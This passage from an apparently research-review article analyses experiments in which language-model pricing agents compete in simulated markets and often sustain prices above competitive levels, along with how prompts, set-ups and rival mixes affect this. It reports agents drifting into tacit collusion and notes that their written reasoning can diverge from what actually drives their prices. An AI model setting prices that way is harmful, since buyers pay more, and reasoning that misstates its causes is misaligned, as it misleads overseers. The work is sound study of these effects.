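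So far this is only a correlation between what agents write and what they charge. To test for cause and effect, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to the start of one of rounds 2 to 13, which can't be done with human subjects. They replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence from another run, such as a warning to avoid drastic price cuts because of the risk of a price war. They also erased the agent's file of insights so that it wouldn't contradict the new plan, but left the price table unchanged. The agent then set a price, which the researchers compared with its original price in that round. Testing three sentences on each of two agents in 12 rounds of 42 runs gave 3,024 comparisons.

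Inserting the warning about price wars into agents' notes raised prices by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the distance between the competitive and the monopoly price. The increase was 0.058 for agents with the undercutting prompt and 0.020 for those with the profit prompt. Fish and colleagues infer that the profit prompt already inclines an agent to avoid price wars, even when its notes do not mention them, so the warning has less effect.

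Erasing the insights could have raised prices by itself, but a second experiment helps to rule this out. The researchers made the same replacements in the same rounds and again erased the insights, but inserted plans to undercut the rival. Prices fell by 0.038 on average (0.050 under the profit prompt and 0.025 under the undercutting prompt). Since the insights were erased in both experiments, the difference of 0.077 between their results must come from the inserted words. The difference was 0.070 under the profit prompt and 0.083 under the undercutting prompt, so agents responded to their notes to a similar degree under either prompt.

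These experiments measure one price, set immediately after the change and early in a run. They do not show whether the run would have ended at a higher price, whereas the main results come from rounds 251 to 300. It is also unclear how much a worry that appears in so few sentences affects the final price. When Fish and colleagues sorted all the sentences into 20 groups by meaning, they found broader differences between the two prompts. Agents with the profit prompt wrote more about staying in a price range that had worked and about reacting to the competitor, while those with the undercutting prompt wrote more about exploring and undercutting. One group consisted largely of plans to reduce production costs, which the agents could not do.

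That last group is a reminder that a model's written reasons may have little to do with its choices. Fish and colleagues cite several papers on this danger and respond to it with their experiment replacing the agents' notes. The experiment establishes that the notes influence prices, but not that they are the main cause. Keppo and colleagues are more cautious, treating their own agents' written reasoning as suggestive rather than as an explanation of the mechanism.

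Lee and Park compared the causes given in the reasoning of nine models with the causes that statistical tests identified from their prices. The closeness of the match was not clearly related to profits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a profit index of 0.98 in the two-seller market but one of the poorest matches. Its reasoning used cooperative terms when it priced cooperatively, so it was a fair guide to the model's stance, though not to what influenced its prices.

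The models may instead be repeating lessons from their training text, which surely includes business advice against price wars and may include academic papers on this market. Buyers would pay the same high prices in either case. Fish and colleagues accept that this explanation is plausible and say that nobody can yet trace such behaviour to particular documents. They argue that learning from training text would make the problem worse, because every new antitrust case or paper on collusion adds to the text that future models learn from.

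The source does matter for predicting other markets, because a model that had memorised the answer to this one might behave differently elsewhere. The researchers varied the currency unit, so that the monopoly price was about 1.93 in some runs and 6.16 or 19.25 in others, and Garra found no significant difference between the units. Simple recall of the benchmark prices is therefore unlikely. However, a general habit of avoiding price wars would also work across currency units, and GPT-5.2 came out almost two years after the first version of the Fish paper, so its training data could include the experiment.

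### How the agents respond to a price cut

A warning about price wars makes sense only if the rival would respond to a cut. Fish and colleagues estimated that response from rounds 101 to 300 of the main runs, using the equation

$$p_{i,t} = b + k\,p_{i,t-1} + r\,p_{j,t-1}$$

Here *pᵢ* is one agent's price, *pⱼ* is its rival's, *b* is a constant for each seller and run, *r* measures how far the agent follows the rival's last price, and *k* measures how much of its own last price it carries over. If the rival cuts its price for one round and then restores it, the agent's price is lower than it would otherwise have been by *r* times the cut in the next round, *k* × *r* times the cut in the round after, and so on. These reductions add up to *r*/(1 − *k*) times the cut.

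| | Carry-over *k* | Response *r* | Total response, as a share of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, profit prompt | 0.48 | 0.10 | 20% |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 0.28 | 0.02 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, profit prompt | 0.92 | 0.08 | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, undercutting prompt | 0.83 | 0.17 | 96% |

After a rival cuts its price by 0.10, a GPT-4 agent with the profit prompt lowers its own price by about 0.010, then 0.005, then 0.002. Fish and colleagues describe this response as consistent with a reward-punishment strategy, and they note that it is stronger and lasts longer under the prompt that also produces higher prices.

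The direction of the response is not strong evidence of punishment, though, because a short-sighted seller that gave the best reply to its rival's last price would also follow a cut. In this market, it would lower its price by about 0.04 after a cut of 0.10. The GPT-4 agents lowered theirs by much less. The level of their prices distinguishes them from short-sighted sellers, who would end up at 1.47 if they kept making best replies.

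The response also looks too mild to deter price cuts. If both sellers charge the monopoly price and one drops to its best reply of 1.66 for a single round, it gains about 0.07 in profit. On the estimates for the profit prompt, the rival's reaction then reduces its profit by less than 0.03 in total over all later rounds, so a patient seller that knew this would cut its price. If worry about a price war does keep GPT-4's prices up, that worry seems exaggerated. However, the estimates average over mostly small price changes, and an agent might respond more harshly to a large, obvious cut.

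Garra's figures further weaken the case that punishment explains the gap between the prompts. Each DeepSeek agent's price depended so heavily on its last one that a cut had effects for many rounds, and by the same calculation the total response would make a cut from the monopoly price unprofitable. Yet these agents charged less than GPT-4's did. Their immediate response was also larger under the undercutting prompt, where prices were lowest, which is the reverse of the GPT-4 result. Garra cautions that the estimates may mainly reflect prices that had already settled. The agents' plans did differ between the prompts as expected. They contained 1,610 sentences about price wars, and most of those about avoiding them came from the profit prompt, but Garra did not repeat the experiment with replaced notes.

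### Is this collusion?

Fish and colleagues call their result "autonomous algorithmic collusion", which they deliberately define broadly as any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without being designed to do so. The GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 agents meet this definition. It is less clear that they use reward-punishment strategies, which *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives as the economist Joseph Harrington's test for collusion. The agents write about avoiding price wars and react a little to each other's prices, but Fish and colleagues did not force an agent to cut its price and observe the rival's response, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learning. Such a test would also need a forced price rise for comparison, because most of the Q-learning pairs of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso returned to their old prices after either a forced cut or a forced rise.

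*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes programs that learn strategies such as avoiding price wars from programs whose statistical mistakes happen to keep prices high. High prices caused by such mistakes may not last. Keystone's falling prices would fit this second case, and so do the estimated responses of the GPT-4 agents, since their rivals could apparently have gained by cutting their prices.

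One group of economists, quoted in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, rejects such distinctions, arguing that the prices harm consumers regardless of what kind of program sets them. *Learning to Charge More* proves that high prices can persist even between Q-learning sellers that never punish.

Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for their language model sellers because of its legal connotations. A legal case against the two GPT-4 agents would be weak, since they made no agreement and intent would be hard to find. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said it would not and that fixing prices with competitors is illegal in many places. A shop owner could ask the same question in good faith, get that answer, and then install an agent that keeps prices well above the competitive level.

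## How does the agent's set-up decide whether prices hold or fall?

Most of the agents described so far had a similar set-up. Garra, Lee, Fish and colleagues, and Keppo and colleagues all listed the rivals' past prices round by round and asked the model for a single price. Bichler and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash for most of their experiments and varied the set-up. Prices stayed close to the monopoly level with one set-up and fell almost to cost with another.

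Sellers face stronger competition in their main market than in the logit market. The goods are identical and cost 0.10 a unit to make. Buyers take 1,000 units a round from the cheapest seller at any price up to 0.36, and sellers that tie split the sales. Most programs choose from 21 prices, spaced 0.013 apart. If two sellers both charge 0.36, each earns 130, but either could earn 247 by charging 0.347. Undercutting remains profitable until prices are near cost. At 0.126 each seller earns 13, and a seller that cut its price to 0.113 would win all the sales but still earn 13. The competitive prices for two sellers are therefore 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126, while for three or more they are 0.100 and 0.113.

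Standard learning programs nearly always end up in that range. In a ten-million-round test of seven such programs, with ten runs per pairing, Bichler and colleagues found that 25 of the 28 pairings did. One exception was UCB against itself, at 0.343. The other two involved PPO, a method that gradually adjusts its pricing towards higher total profit. Those markets ended at 0.166 against UCB and 0.219 against weighted fictitious play, a program that gives the best reply to the rival's recent prices. PPO's other five pairings were competitive, so aiming at long-run profit is not enough to keep prices up. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* also found high prices when UCB played itself, but the effect was much weaker with more than three sellers.

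Prices can take a long time to reach the competitive range. A full-information program uses the rival's price to calculate what each of the 21 possible prices would have earned. A bandit program, such as UCB, learns only what its own price earned. Two full-information programs settled within 10,000 rounds. Pairs with no full-information program took a median of 640,000 rounds, which is 73 years at one price an hour. The experiments with language models lasted at most 2,000 rounds in this market, so a bandit rival was experimenting throughout.

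### Two set-ups for one model

The first set-up, called the single-price agent here, is the one Fish and colleagues used with the profit prompt. The agent sees a raw history of 100 rounds, including the rival's prices, and sets one new price every round.

The distribution agent decides only once every 25 rounds. It gives a probability for each of the 21 prices, and a program draws a price from that distribution in each of the next 25 rounds. The agent is given a summary of the last 75 rounds, with one row per price showing how often it charged that price, the average sales and profit, and the trend. It isn't shown the rival's prices, and its prompt is neutral. This set-up is also cheaper, because 2,000 rounds take 80 calls to the model instead of 2,000.

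When two single-price agents competed, the market price averaged 0.322 at the end of five runs of 300 rounds. With two distribution agents, it averaged 0.113 at the end of ten runs of 2,000 rounds. Buyers kept 15% of the total gains from trade in the first case and 95% in the second. But the single-price runs were short, and the falling prices in Keystone's experiment took more than 300 rounds to reach the competitive level.

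A second version of the distribution agent, which decides every 50 rounds and uses the profit prompt, also ended at 0.113, so the neutral prompt does not explain the low prices. The team's method of choosing the two versions may have contributed. They tested each of ten candidates against copies of itself and chose the 25-round version partly for its low regret, a criterion that favours competitive pricing. They chose the 50-round version for its high prices and profits, after dropping the candidates with the worst scores on regret and similar measures. Even this version fell to 0.113, which suggests that low prices are typical of the set-up, though the dropped candidates may have included those that kept prices highest.

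### Which difference brings prices down?

The two agents differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues started from the single-price agent and changed its features separately and in combination. They ran each variant five times in the two-seller logit market and measured prices over the last 100 rounds.

| Change to the single-price agent | Average price index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Picks from a list of 21 prices | 1.09 |
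| Gives a distribution over the 21 prices | 1.07 |
| Picks from the list, sees only the last 5 rounds | 1.13 |
| Cannot see the rival's price | 0.56 |
| Sees a summary instead of the raw history | 0.53 |
| Summary, rival's price hidden | 0.31 |
| Summary, rival's price hidden, distribution | 0.24 |
| The same, deciding every 50 rounds | 0.14 |

The form of the output made little difference. The values above 1 partly reflect slightly different benchmarks for the price list. The information shown to the agent mattered much more. Hiding the rival's price lowered the average index by 0.41, but the five runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93, and the highest fell within the unchanged agent's range of 0.92 to 1.01. Summarising the history lowered the index by 0.44, and all five runs were below the unchanged agent's range. Making both changes lowered it by 0.66, less than the sum of their separate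 effects. Deciding every 50 rounds did not lower prices when the agent kept its raw history, but that result rests on only two decisions per seller in each run.

A summary lowers prices even when it includes the rival's prices. It reports the rival's average price alongside each price the agent charged, so it omits the order of events. From a raw history, an agent can see that its rival cut its price one round after the agent did. Five rounds are enough to show this, and prices stayed high with five. The order of moves may therefore matter more than the amount of data, although Bichler and colleagues did not test the effect of order separately.

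The low prices seem to come from competition rather than confusion. In the variants with high prices, the two sellers could together have gained 14 to 18 a round by switching to their best replies, compared with a joint profit of about 67. In the variants that combined a summary with hidden prices, they could have gained less than 3. These agents also kept adjusting their prices, while the unchanged agents repeated their last price in 92% of their final 50 decisions.

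The set-up also changed the agents' notes, which the researchers searched for phrases about a rival's reactions, price wars, undercutting and similar topics. Between 96% and 99% of notes contained such phrases when the agent saw a raw history with the rival's prices, whatever the form of its output. When the agent saw a summary and the rival's prices were hidden, 3% to 6% did. But writing about the rival is evidently not enough to keep prices up. When only the history was summarized, 82% of notes still discussed the rival, compared with 45% when only the rival's price was hidden, yet prices were about the same in the two cases.

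### How two distribution agents walk each other down

To explain the fall, Bichler and colleagues fitted a simple search model to the 25-round distribution agent. They number the prices from 0, at cost, to 20, at the ceiling, and give each price *k* a score. With the fitted values, the score is

$$S_k = v_k - 0.018\,\phi_k - 0.096\,\max(0,\,k-m)$$

Here *v* is the recent profit at that price as a share of the monopoly profit of 260, *φ* measures how often that price recently failed to sell anything, and *m* is the price the agent charged most often in the last 25 rounds. The newest result at a price makes up 82% of its *v*, so older results have little effect.

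Between 55% and 60% of each new distribution repeats the agent's own recent prices. About 35% goes mainly to the prices with the highest scores. The remaining 7% or 8% is spread over the four prices just above *m* to test higher prices. There is little other incentive to raise the price, because a price one step higher can add at most 0.05 to *v*, even if it sells to every buyer, and the penalty for that step is 0.096.

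Suppose two such agents mostly charge 0.230 and sometimes a neighbouring price. In a round when both charge 0.230, each earns 65. When one draws 0.217, it earns 117 and the other earns nothing. After 25 rounds, each agent's summary shows better results for 0.217 than for 0.230, so both shift towards 0.217. The same comparison then favours 0.204 over 0.217, and prices keep falling in this way until they reach the competitive range.

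Upward probes rarely reverse the fall, because a higher price sells nothing unless the rival charges at least as much in the same round. If each agent probes in 7% of rounds, both probe together in about one round in 200. Even when a joint probe succeeds, the next failure at that price erases most of the memory of the success.

Bichler and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of the model lowers its price one step at a time until it reaches the competitive range. The proof relies on the penalty for failed prices, which is close to zero in the fitted model. Prices fall in the fitted model because of the penalty for higher prices, which the proof leaves out. The proof therefore supports the downward direction of the search, but through a different mechanism from the one in the fitted model.

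The fitted model predicts the agent fairly well. In 78% of decisions the agent's average price moved by less than one step, so a forecast of no change is hard to beat. In the other 22%, the search part of the model was more accurate than that forecast in all seven match-ups tested. The researchers then let the full model play in the agent's place in 70 games. Its final price differed from the agent's by 0.020 on average, or about one and a half steps, while simpler rules were off by 0.033 to 0.074. The researchers added the model's tendency to repeat old prices after noticing that the model undercut too often without it.

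### Profits against standard programs

Searching for lower prices is profitable against an opponent that learns slowly. Bichler and colleagues tested the 25-round distribution agent against four standard programs (Exp3, BM-RM, PPO and UCB). Over 2,000 rounds, it earned 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit against each, averaged over ten runs. Near the end, it set the lower price in 57% to 60% of rounds. Market prices were between 0.142 and 0.173, so buyers still kept 72% to 84% of the gains from trade.

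These rivals were easy to undercut because the settings chosen for runs of this length made Exp3 pick a price at random in 30% of rounds and BM-RM in half of them. The result shows what a seller might gain in the first 2,000 rounds, while such programs are still experimenting, but not what it would earn once they had settled.

The single-price agent also did well against a bandit program, taking 63% of the profit against Exp3, but it took less than half against two full-information programs. One of these, coin betting, stayed one or two steps below the agent's high prices and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 rounds the agent stopped setting high prices, and both sellers' prices fell to about 0.19. Against the other, weighted fictitious play, the agent's share was 46% over 100 rounds and about 35% in the last 40. The agent earned 75% against a third full-information program, regret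 matching, but the sellers' combined profit there was only 16% of the monopoly level. Each of these results comes from a single run, and all of them used the single-price agent, so they don't establish that the distribution agent would lose its advantage too.

The single-price agent's high prices depend on a rival that also keeps its prices high. In the logit market, the agent's price index was 1.11 against a copy of itself, 0.36 against Exp3, about 0.20 against PPO and UCB, and 0.04 against full-information regret matching, with two to five runs for each. Even a very simple rival can keep prices up. In the winner-takes-all market, the agent faced a rule that raises its price by one step after a sale and lowers it by one step otherwise. From round 3, the agent matched the rule's price. A tie counts as a sale, so the rule kept raising its price, and both reached the ceiling in round 21.

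### Anchor and harvest

Prices in markets that mix two set-ups do not always end up halfway between the prices each set-up produces alone. Bichler and colleagues ran the single-price agent against a distribution agent that decides every round, and against a copy of itself that reads a summary. They also tried markets with three and four sellers. Each row of the table is a single run of 300 rounds, and the figures cover the last 100. Sellers could see their rivals' prices unless otherwise noted.

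| Sellers | Market price | Largest share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| Single-price, distribution | 0.356 | Distribution, 66% |
| The same, prices hidden from the distribution agent | 0.260 | Distribution, 71% |
| Single-price, single-price with summary | 0.279 | With summary, 86% |
| The same, prices hidden from the agent with the summary | 0.254 | Without summary, 75% |
| One single-price, two distribution | 0.118 | Single-price, 89% |
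| Two single-price, one distribution | 0.112 | One single-price, 61% |
| Three single-price | 0.260 | 42% |
| Four single-price | 0.360 | 25% each |

In the first run, both agents moved to the top of the price range after about 45 rounds. From then on the single-price agent charged 0.36. The distribution agent matched it in two thirds of the last 100 rounds, and in the rest it charged 0.347 and took every sale. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest", in which one seller, the anchor, holds or keeps restoring a high price and another takes sales by pricing below it. Despite being undercut, the anchor earned about 87 a round, compared with 13 at most if both sellers had charged competitive prices.

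When the distribution agent couldn't see the anchor's price, it learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. It could no longer price exactly one step below the anchor, and prices rose and fell in cycles. The single-price agent occasionally undercut its rival to win back customers, then returned to a high price. Hiding prices lowered the average price here but did not make the market competitive, so the same change can have a much weaker effect when the rival has a different set-up.

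Lee found a similar split of profit in markets that mixed models from different companies, with 20 runs for each mixture. The model that settled at the highest price earned less than the rivals that priced a few cents below it, and after round 30 it cut its own price in response to only 22% of new undercuts.

A second harvester can start a price war. A single harvester only has to price one step below the anchor. Two harvesters also have to undercut each other, and while they do, the anchor sells nothing and has no reason to hold its price. In all three markets with a mix of three sellers, the price fell to the competitive range or just above it. In the market with one single-price agent and two distribution agents, the single-price agent took most of the remaining profit. It could name any price, so it charged slightly less than the lowest prices on its rivals' list.

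The number of sellers alone does not determine whether prices hold or fall. Three single-price agents had repeated price wars, each followed by a jump back to a high price, much like the cycles Edgeworth described. Four such agents failed to keep prices up at first, but all charged the ceiling price from round 74 on. Each set-up was run only once, so the difference could be chance.

Three more runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, again with visible prices. Without reasoning, a single-price agent and its counterpart with a summary both charged 0.36 in almost every round and shared the profit equally. With a medium level of reasoning, the market price stayed high, at 0.335, but the agent with the raw history took 96% of the profit, whereas with Gemini the agent with the summary had taken most of it. The Terra seller that kept its price high earned only about 9 a round, no more than in a competitive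 market. Two single-price agents with medium reasoning took turns restoring and undercutting a high price. The price averaged 0.295, and they split the profit 55 to 45. High prices are therefore not unique to Gemini, but the set-up alone does not determine which seller benefits.

The profits also suggest which set-up a seller would choose. Two single-price agents earned about 110 a round each, and two distribution agents about 6.5 each. When one of each competed with visible prices, the distribution agent earned about 168 and the single-price agent about 87. On these figures, a seller does better with the set-up its rival doesn't have, and each would prefer its rival to be the single-price agent. The comparison is rough because the mixed market is a single run and its distribution agent decided more often than the ones that competed with each other. When the distribution agent couldn't see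 its rival's prices, it earned about 113, hardly more than a single-price agent earned against another. Whether or not prices were visible, a seller facing a distribution agent earned far more by holding a high price than by also trying lower ones.

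## Do different models, horizons or more sellers break up high prices?

If a seller earns more with a set-up that its rival lacks, most real markets will contain a mix of pricing agents. Keppo and colleagues tested several kinds of mix in the logit market and also varied the number of sellers. Their main agents ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is openly available and which the team could run on its own machines.

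Much like the GPT-4 agents, each agent sees up to 100 past rounds and sets one price a round. Its prompt also states a discount factor, which is 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a short-sighted one. A run ends once all prices have stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row, or after round 1,000. Each row of the table averages ten runs, and the agents are patient unless otherwise noted.

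| Sellers | Price | Above 1.47 | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.80 | 22% | 0.73 |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | 0% | 0 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 0.32 |
| One agent without the rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.23 |
| Larger model, smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Agent, Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51* | 2% | 0.07 |
| Agent, Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58* | 8% | 0.24 |
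| Three agents | 2.00 | 36% | 1.00 |
| Four agents | 1.63 | 11% | 0.42 |
| Five agents | 1.51* | 3% | 0.26 |

The percentages compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the price index uses the benchmarks for the actual number of sellers. An asterisk marks markets whose prices never converged. The figure given for these markets is the lowest price any seller charged in round 1,000, so the average price was probably higher.

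### Patience and information

Two agents told that their discount factor was zero charged the competitive price, so the instruction does change this model's behaviour. Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 vaguer advice to prefer earlier profit, which had barely any effect.

The pair with one agent of each kind ended at a price of 1.62, almost exactly halfway between the two uniform pairs. The grim-trigger model of Keppo and colleagues predicts 1.47 for this mixed pair, because in that model prices stay high only if both sellers are patient.

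Price leadership could explain the difference. Suppose the short-sighted seller always gives its best reply to the patient seller's last price. If the patient seller holds its price at 1.64, the short-sighted seller charges 1.55. The patient seller then earns 0.237 a round, compared with 0.223 at the competitive price, and no other steady price would earn it more. The short-sighted seller earns 0.295. The patient seller gains without making any threat, because its rival follows it part of the way up. In the mixed run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent settled at 1.65 and the short-sighted one at 1.60.

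In another pair, both agents were patient but one saw only its own prices, sales and profits. In the detailed run it stayed at 1.60, while the better-informed agent tried a higher price, got no response and eventually settled at 1.55. To model such cases, Keppo and colleagues suppose that a rival notices a price cut only with probability *ρ*. The patience that collusion requires then becomes

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^{D}-\pi^{M}}{\pi^{D}-\pi^{M}+\rho\,(\pi^{M}-\pi^{N})}$$

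With the profits in this market, the threshold discount factor is 0.39 if the rival notices every cut, 0.56 if it notices half of them and 0.87 if it notices one in ten. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 should still cooperate with a rival that notices only one cut in 25. The uninformed agent could notice cuts more often than that, because its own sales fall whenever its rival cuts. The theory correctly predicts the direction of the price change but does not explain such a large drop.

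The experiment also cannot show whether the difference in information mattered, because it had no pair in which both agents lacked the rival's prices. Bichler and colleagues ran such pairs, and their price index also fell, so missing information may be enough to lower prices even when both agents lack it.

Keppo and colleagues repeated four of the two-seller tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs each. They then ran all four again with an added instruction to avoid collusion, which did not explain how to do so.

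| Sellers | Price, ordinary prompt | Price, prompt against collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| One agent without the rival's prices | 2.09 | 1.44 |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.05 | 1.03 |

The researchers' conclusion that differences between sellers again weakened collusion holds for prices but not for profits. Two patient agents charged 2.31 each, well above the monopoly price of 1.93, and at that price their profit index is only 0.14. Replacing one of them with a short-sighted agent lowered the price to 2.00, which helped buyers but also raised the index to 0.96, close to full monopoly profit.

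The prices near 1.05 are too low to be competitive, since the lowest possible best reply is 1.25. At 1.05 each seller earns about a tenth of the competitive profit. The instruction against collusion therefore replaced overpricing with a price war in most pairs. Only the pair with unequal information ended near the competitive price.

### More sellers

The percentages for larger markets overstate the effect of extra sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join, to 1.37 with three, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Three agents charged 46% more than the competitive price for their market size, four charged 23% more and five charged at least 15% more. The average price with three agents was 2.00, exactly the monopoly price for three sellers.

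Prices seem to have been lower with four and five sellers because the agents had trouble settling on a common price. Impatience can't explain the drop, since their discount factor of 0.95 was well above the threshold for sustaining the monopoly price even with ten sellers. Agreement took 195 rounds on average with two agents, 208 with three and 542 with four, and five agents never reached it. Part of this increase comes from the test, though, which requires every pair of prices to be within 5%. Five sellers form ten pairs, and a single outlier counts as failure even when the other four agree.

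Other experiments have found high prices among four or more sellers. In Lee's four-seller markets, described below, the profit index ranged from 0.79 with one model to 0.24 with another, and the markets mostly settled in both cases. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) reports prices above the competitive level in all three of its experiments on a Cournot market with five GPT-4 firms. Some leading firms held back output, which raised the price for everyone. Every firm earned at least the competitive profit, though profits were unequal. Tests with six firms gave similar results. More sellers make high prices harder to reach, but high prices can still occur with four or five.

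### Models from four companies

Lee gave four sellers the same goal and information and varied only the model. The models were each company's cheapest: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee tested 11 combinations, with four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of each model. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds, and the table covers the last 50 rounds. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 rounds.

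| Sellers | Profit index | Average of the same models' uniform markets | Price | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 | – | 1.91 | 19 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 | – | 2.29 | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | 1.51 | 14 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | – | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
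| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

Sellers in the all-GPT market earned less than competitive profits, even though prices were usually high. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and in two they fell below cost. The agents' plans had a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices but no profit calculation, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices from settling in most markets.

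The profit index averaged 0.31 across the mixed markets and 0.40 across the uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mixed markets with two Gemini sellers earned more than the average of the uniform markets for the same models, while the other mixtures earned less.

Lee traces this pattern to the first 30 rounds. In every run, all Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and all Claude sellers opened at 2.50. Prices then fell quickly, but Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing theirs after round 30, so markets that started at higher prices tended to settle at higher prices. DeepSeek cut its price after 63% of new undercuts in the opening phase, which drove Claude's price well below its already lower starting point before Claude almost stopped changing it.

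This explanation suggests that the ranking of models may not hold in other markets. An agent has no sales data when it sets its first price, so 3.00 and 2.50 are guesses, and would be low in a market where the monopoly price was 6. The evidence for individual mixtures is also weak, because none of the seven differences from the uniform average remains significant in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons.

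The evidence for a real effect is strongest in the market with one seller of each kind. It fell short of its average by almost the same amount in two separate batches of runs, and buyers got 94% of what they would gain if prices moved from monopoly to competitive levels. But it had only one Gemini seller, while the high-priced mixtures had two, so the result could come from having four different models or from having fewer sellers that start high. A test with three Gemini sellers and one DeepSeek seller would help separate these explanations.

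### Why the leader earns less

In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini was the leader, charging 1.85 on average while DeepSeek charged 1.79. Under the demand formula, a seller whose price is 0.06 lower sells *e*^(0.06/0.25), or 1.27, times as much. The DeepSeek sellers therefore earn about 18% more profit than the Gemini sellers, because they sell 27% more at a 7% lower margin per unit.

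The Gemini sellers could win those customers back by matching the lower price. At these average prices, a Gemini seller earns 0.167 a round. It would earn 0.187 if it cut its price to 1.79 and no other seller changed theirs. But if the cut started a price war that ended at the competitive price, its profit would fall to 0.082. Tolerating a slightly cheaper rival can therefore make sense, though the experiment doesn't show that the Gemini agents reasoned this way. Lee compares the result to older theories of price leadership, in which the leader gets only the customers its followers don't take.

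Earnings followed the same ranking in all six pairings, with DeepSeek first, then Claude, Gemini and GPT. GPT's losses had a different cause, since its price was often too high just after a partner had cut and too low just after a partner had raised. Lee concludes that a regulator looking for the seller whose agent led prices up will find one that gained less than its followers.

Keppo and colleagues also describe a leader and a follower when they pair a larger model with a smaller one. They call the larger model the leader because it changed its price less often and wrote frequently about avoiding price wars. Yet the larger model charged less than the smaller one for most of the run they describe, and it ended near 1.75 while the smaller one charged about 1.80. Judging by prices, the smaller model kept prices high and the larger one profited from it, as in Lee's markets.

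### A seller that does not go along

Keppo and colleagues trained two Q-learning programs against each other until their choices stopped changing, then matched one with a patient language model agent. In the run they describe in detail, the program had stopped learning. The agent held its price at 1.59 for a while, writing that it wanted to encourage cooperation. The program kept jumping between prices, and the agent lowered its price to 1.51.

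The researchers think Q-learners cannot interpret such signals. Poor training is a simpler explanation. With the published settings, each program tries a random price only about 250 times during training, whereas the table Calvano and colleagues used for this market had 3,375 cells to fill. The test shows that an erratic rival can prevent steady high prices, but it provides little evidence about whether a well-trained one would.

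Replacing one agent in a settled pair can raise prices instead of lowering them. In a small pilot, *Sticky Collusion* (2026) had five pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents compete for 30 rounds. Three pairs settled around the monopoly price and, when left alone, stayed there for ten more rounds. When the researchers instead replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy that had no history, prices stayed in that range for only 9 of 30 rounds across the three pairs. The fresh agents opened near the price ceiling, which pushed prices above the range. Ten rounds per pair are too few to show where prices would have ended.

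A person who sets prices by hand may also refuse to keep them high. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) calculates how far such a person can bring prices down. In its market, *N* sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to make, and the cheapest seller makes the whole sale at any price up to 1. All the sellers start with AI agents whose strategies form an equilibrium of the repeated game, possibly with everyone charging 1. One seller then replaces its agent with a person, whom the paper models as a player with vanishing external regret.

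Suppose the sellers had been sharing the market equally, so that each earned 1/*N* a round. Because the agents' strategies form an equilibrium, no seller can earn more by switching, and the person earns at most 1/*N*. With vanishing external regret, that means no fixed price could have earned the person more than 1/*N* either. It follows that the lowest of the rivals' prices can be above *t* in at most a fraction 1/(*N* × *t*) of rounds. Rivals that price as high as this condition allows produce an average price of

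$$\frac{1+\ln N}{N}$$

That limit is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.60 with four, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. Prices can therefore stay high in a small market with a single undercutter, though they may also fall far below the limit. If *M* sellers set their prices by hand, a separate limit of *M*/*e*^(*M*−1) applies whatever the other sellers do. This second limit is 0.74 for two such sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.20 for four.

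Collina and colleagues prove the limit for one person, up to a constant factor, when the seller who switches had earned no more than the median profit. If the most profitable seller switches instead, the price can stay near 1. It can also stay near 1 in a market of any size if the AI agents recognise the person and adapt, because they then no longer have to keep the person's profit low. Language model agents read the latest prices every round, so they may be closer to this case than to agents with fixed strategies. But one of Bichler and colleagues' single-price agents kept charging the ceiling price while its rival repeatedly undercut it.

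Evidence from people and real shops fits the model's general direction. Collina and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which prices rose as more sellers used AI agents. Lee notes that margins at the German petrol stations did not rise when only one of two local rivals had adopted pricing software.

### Which differences lower prices?

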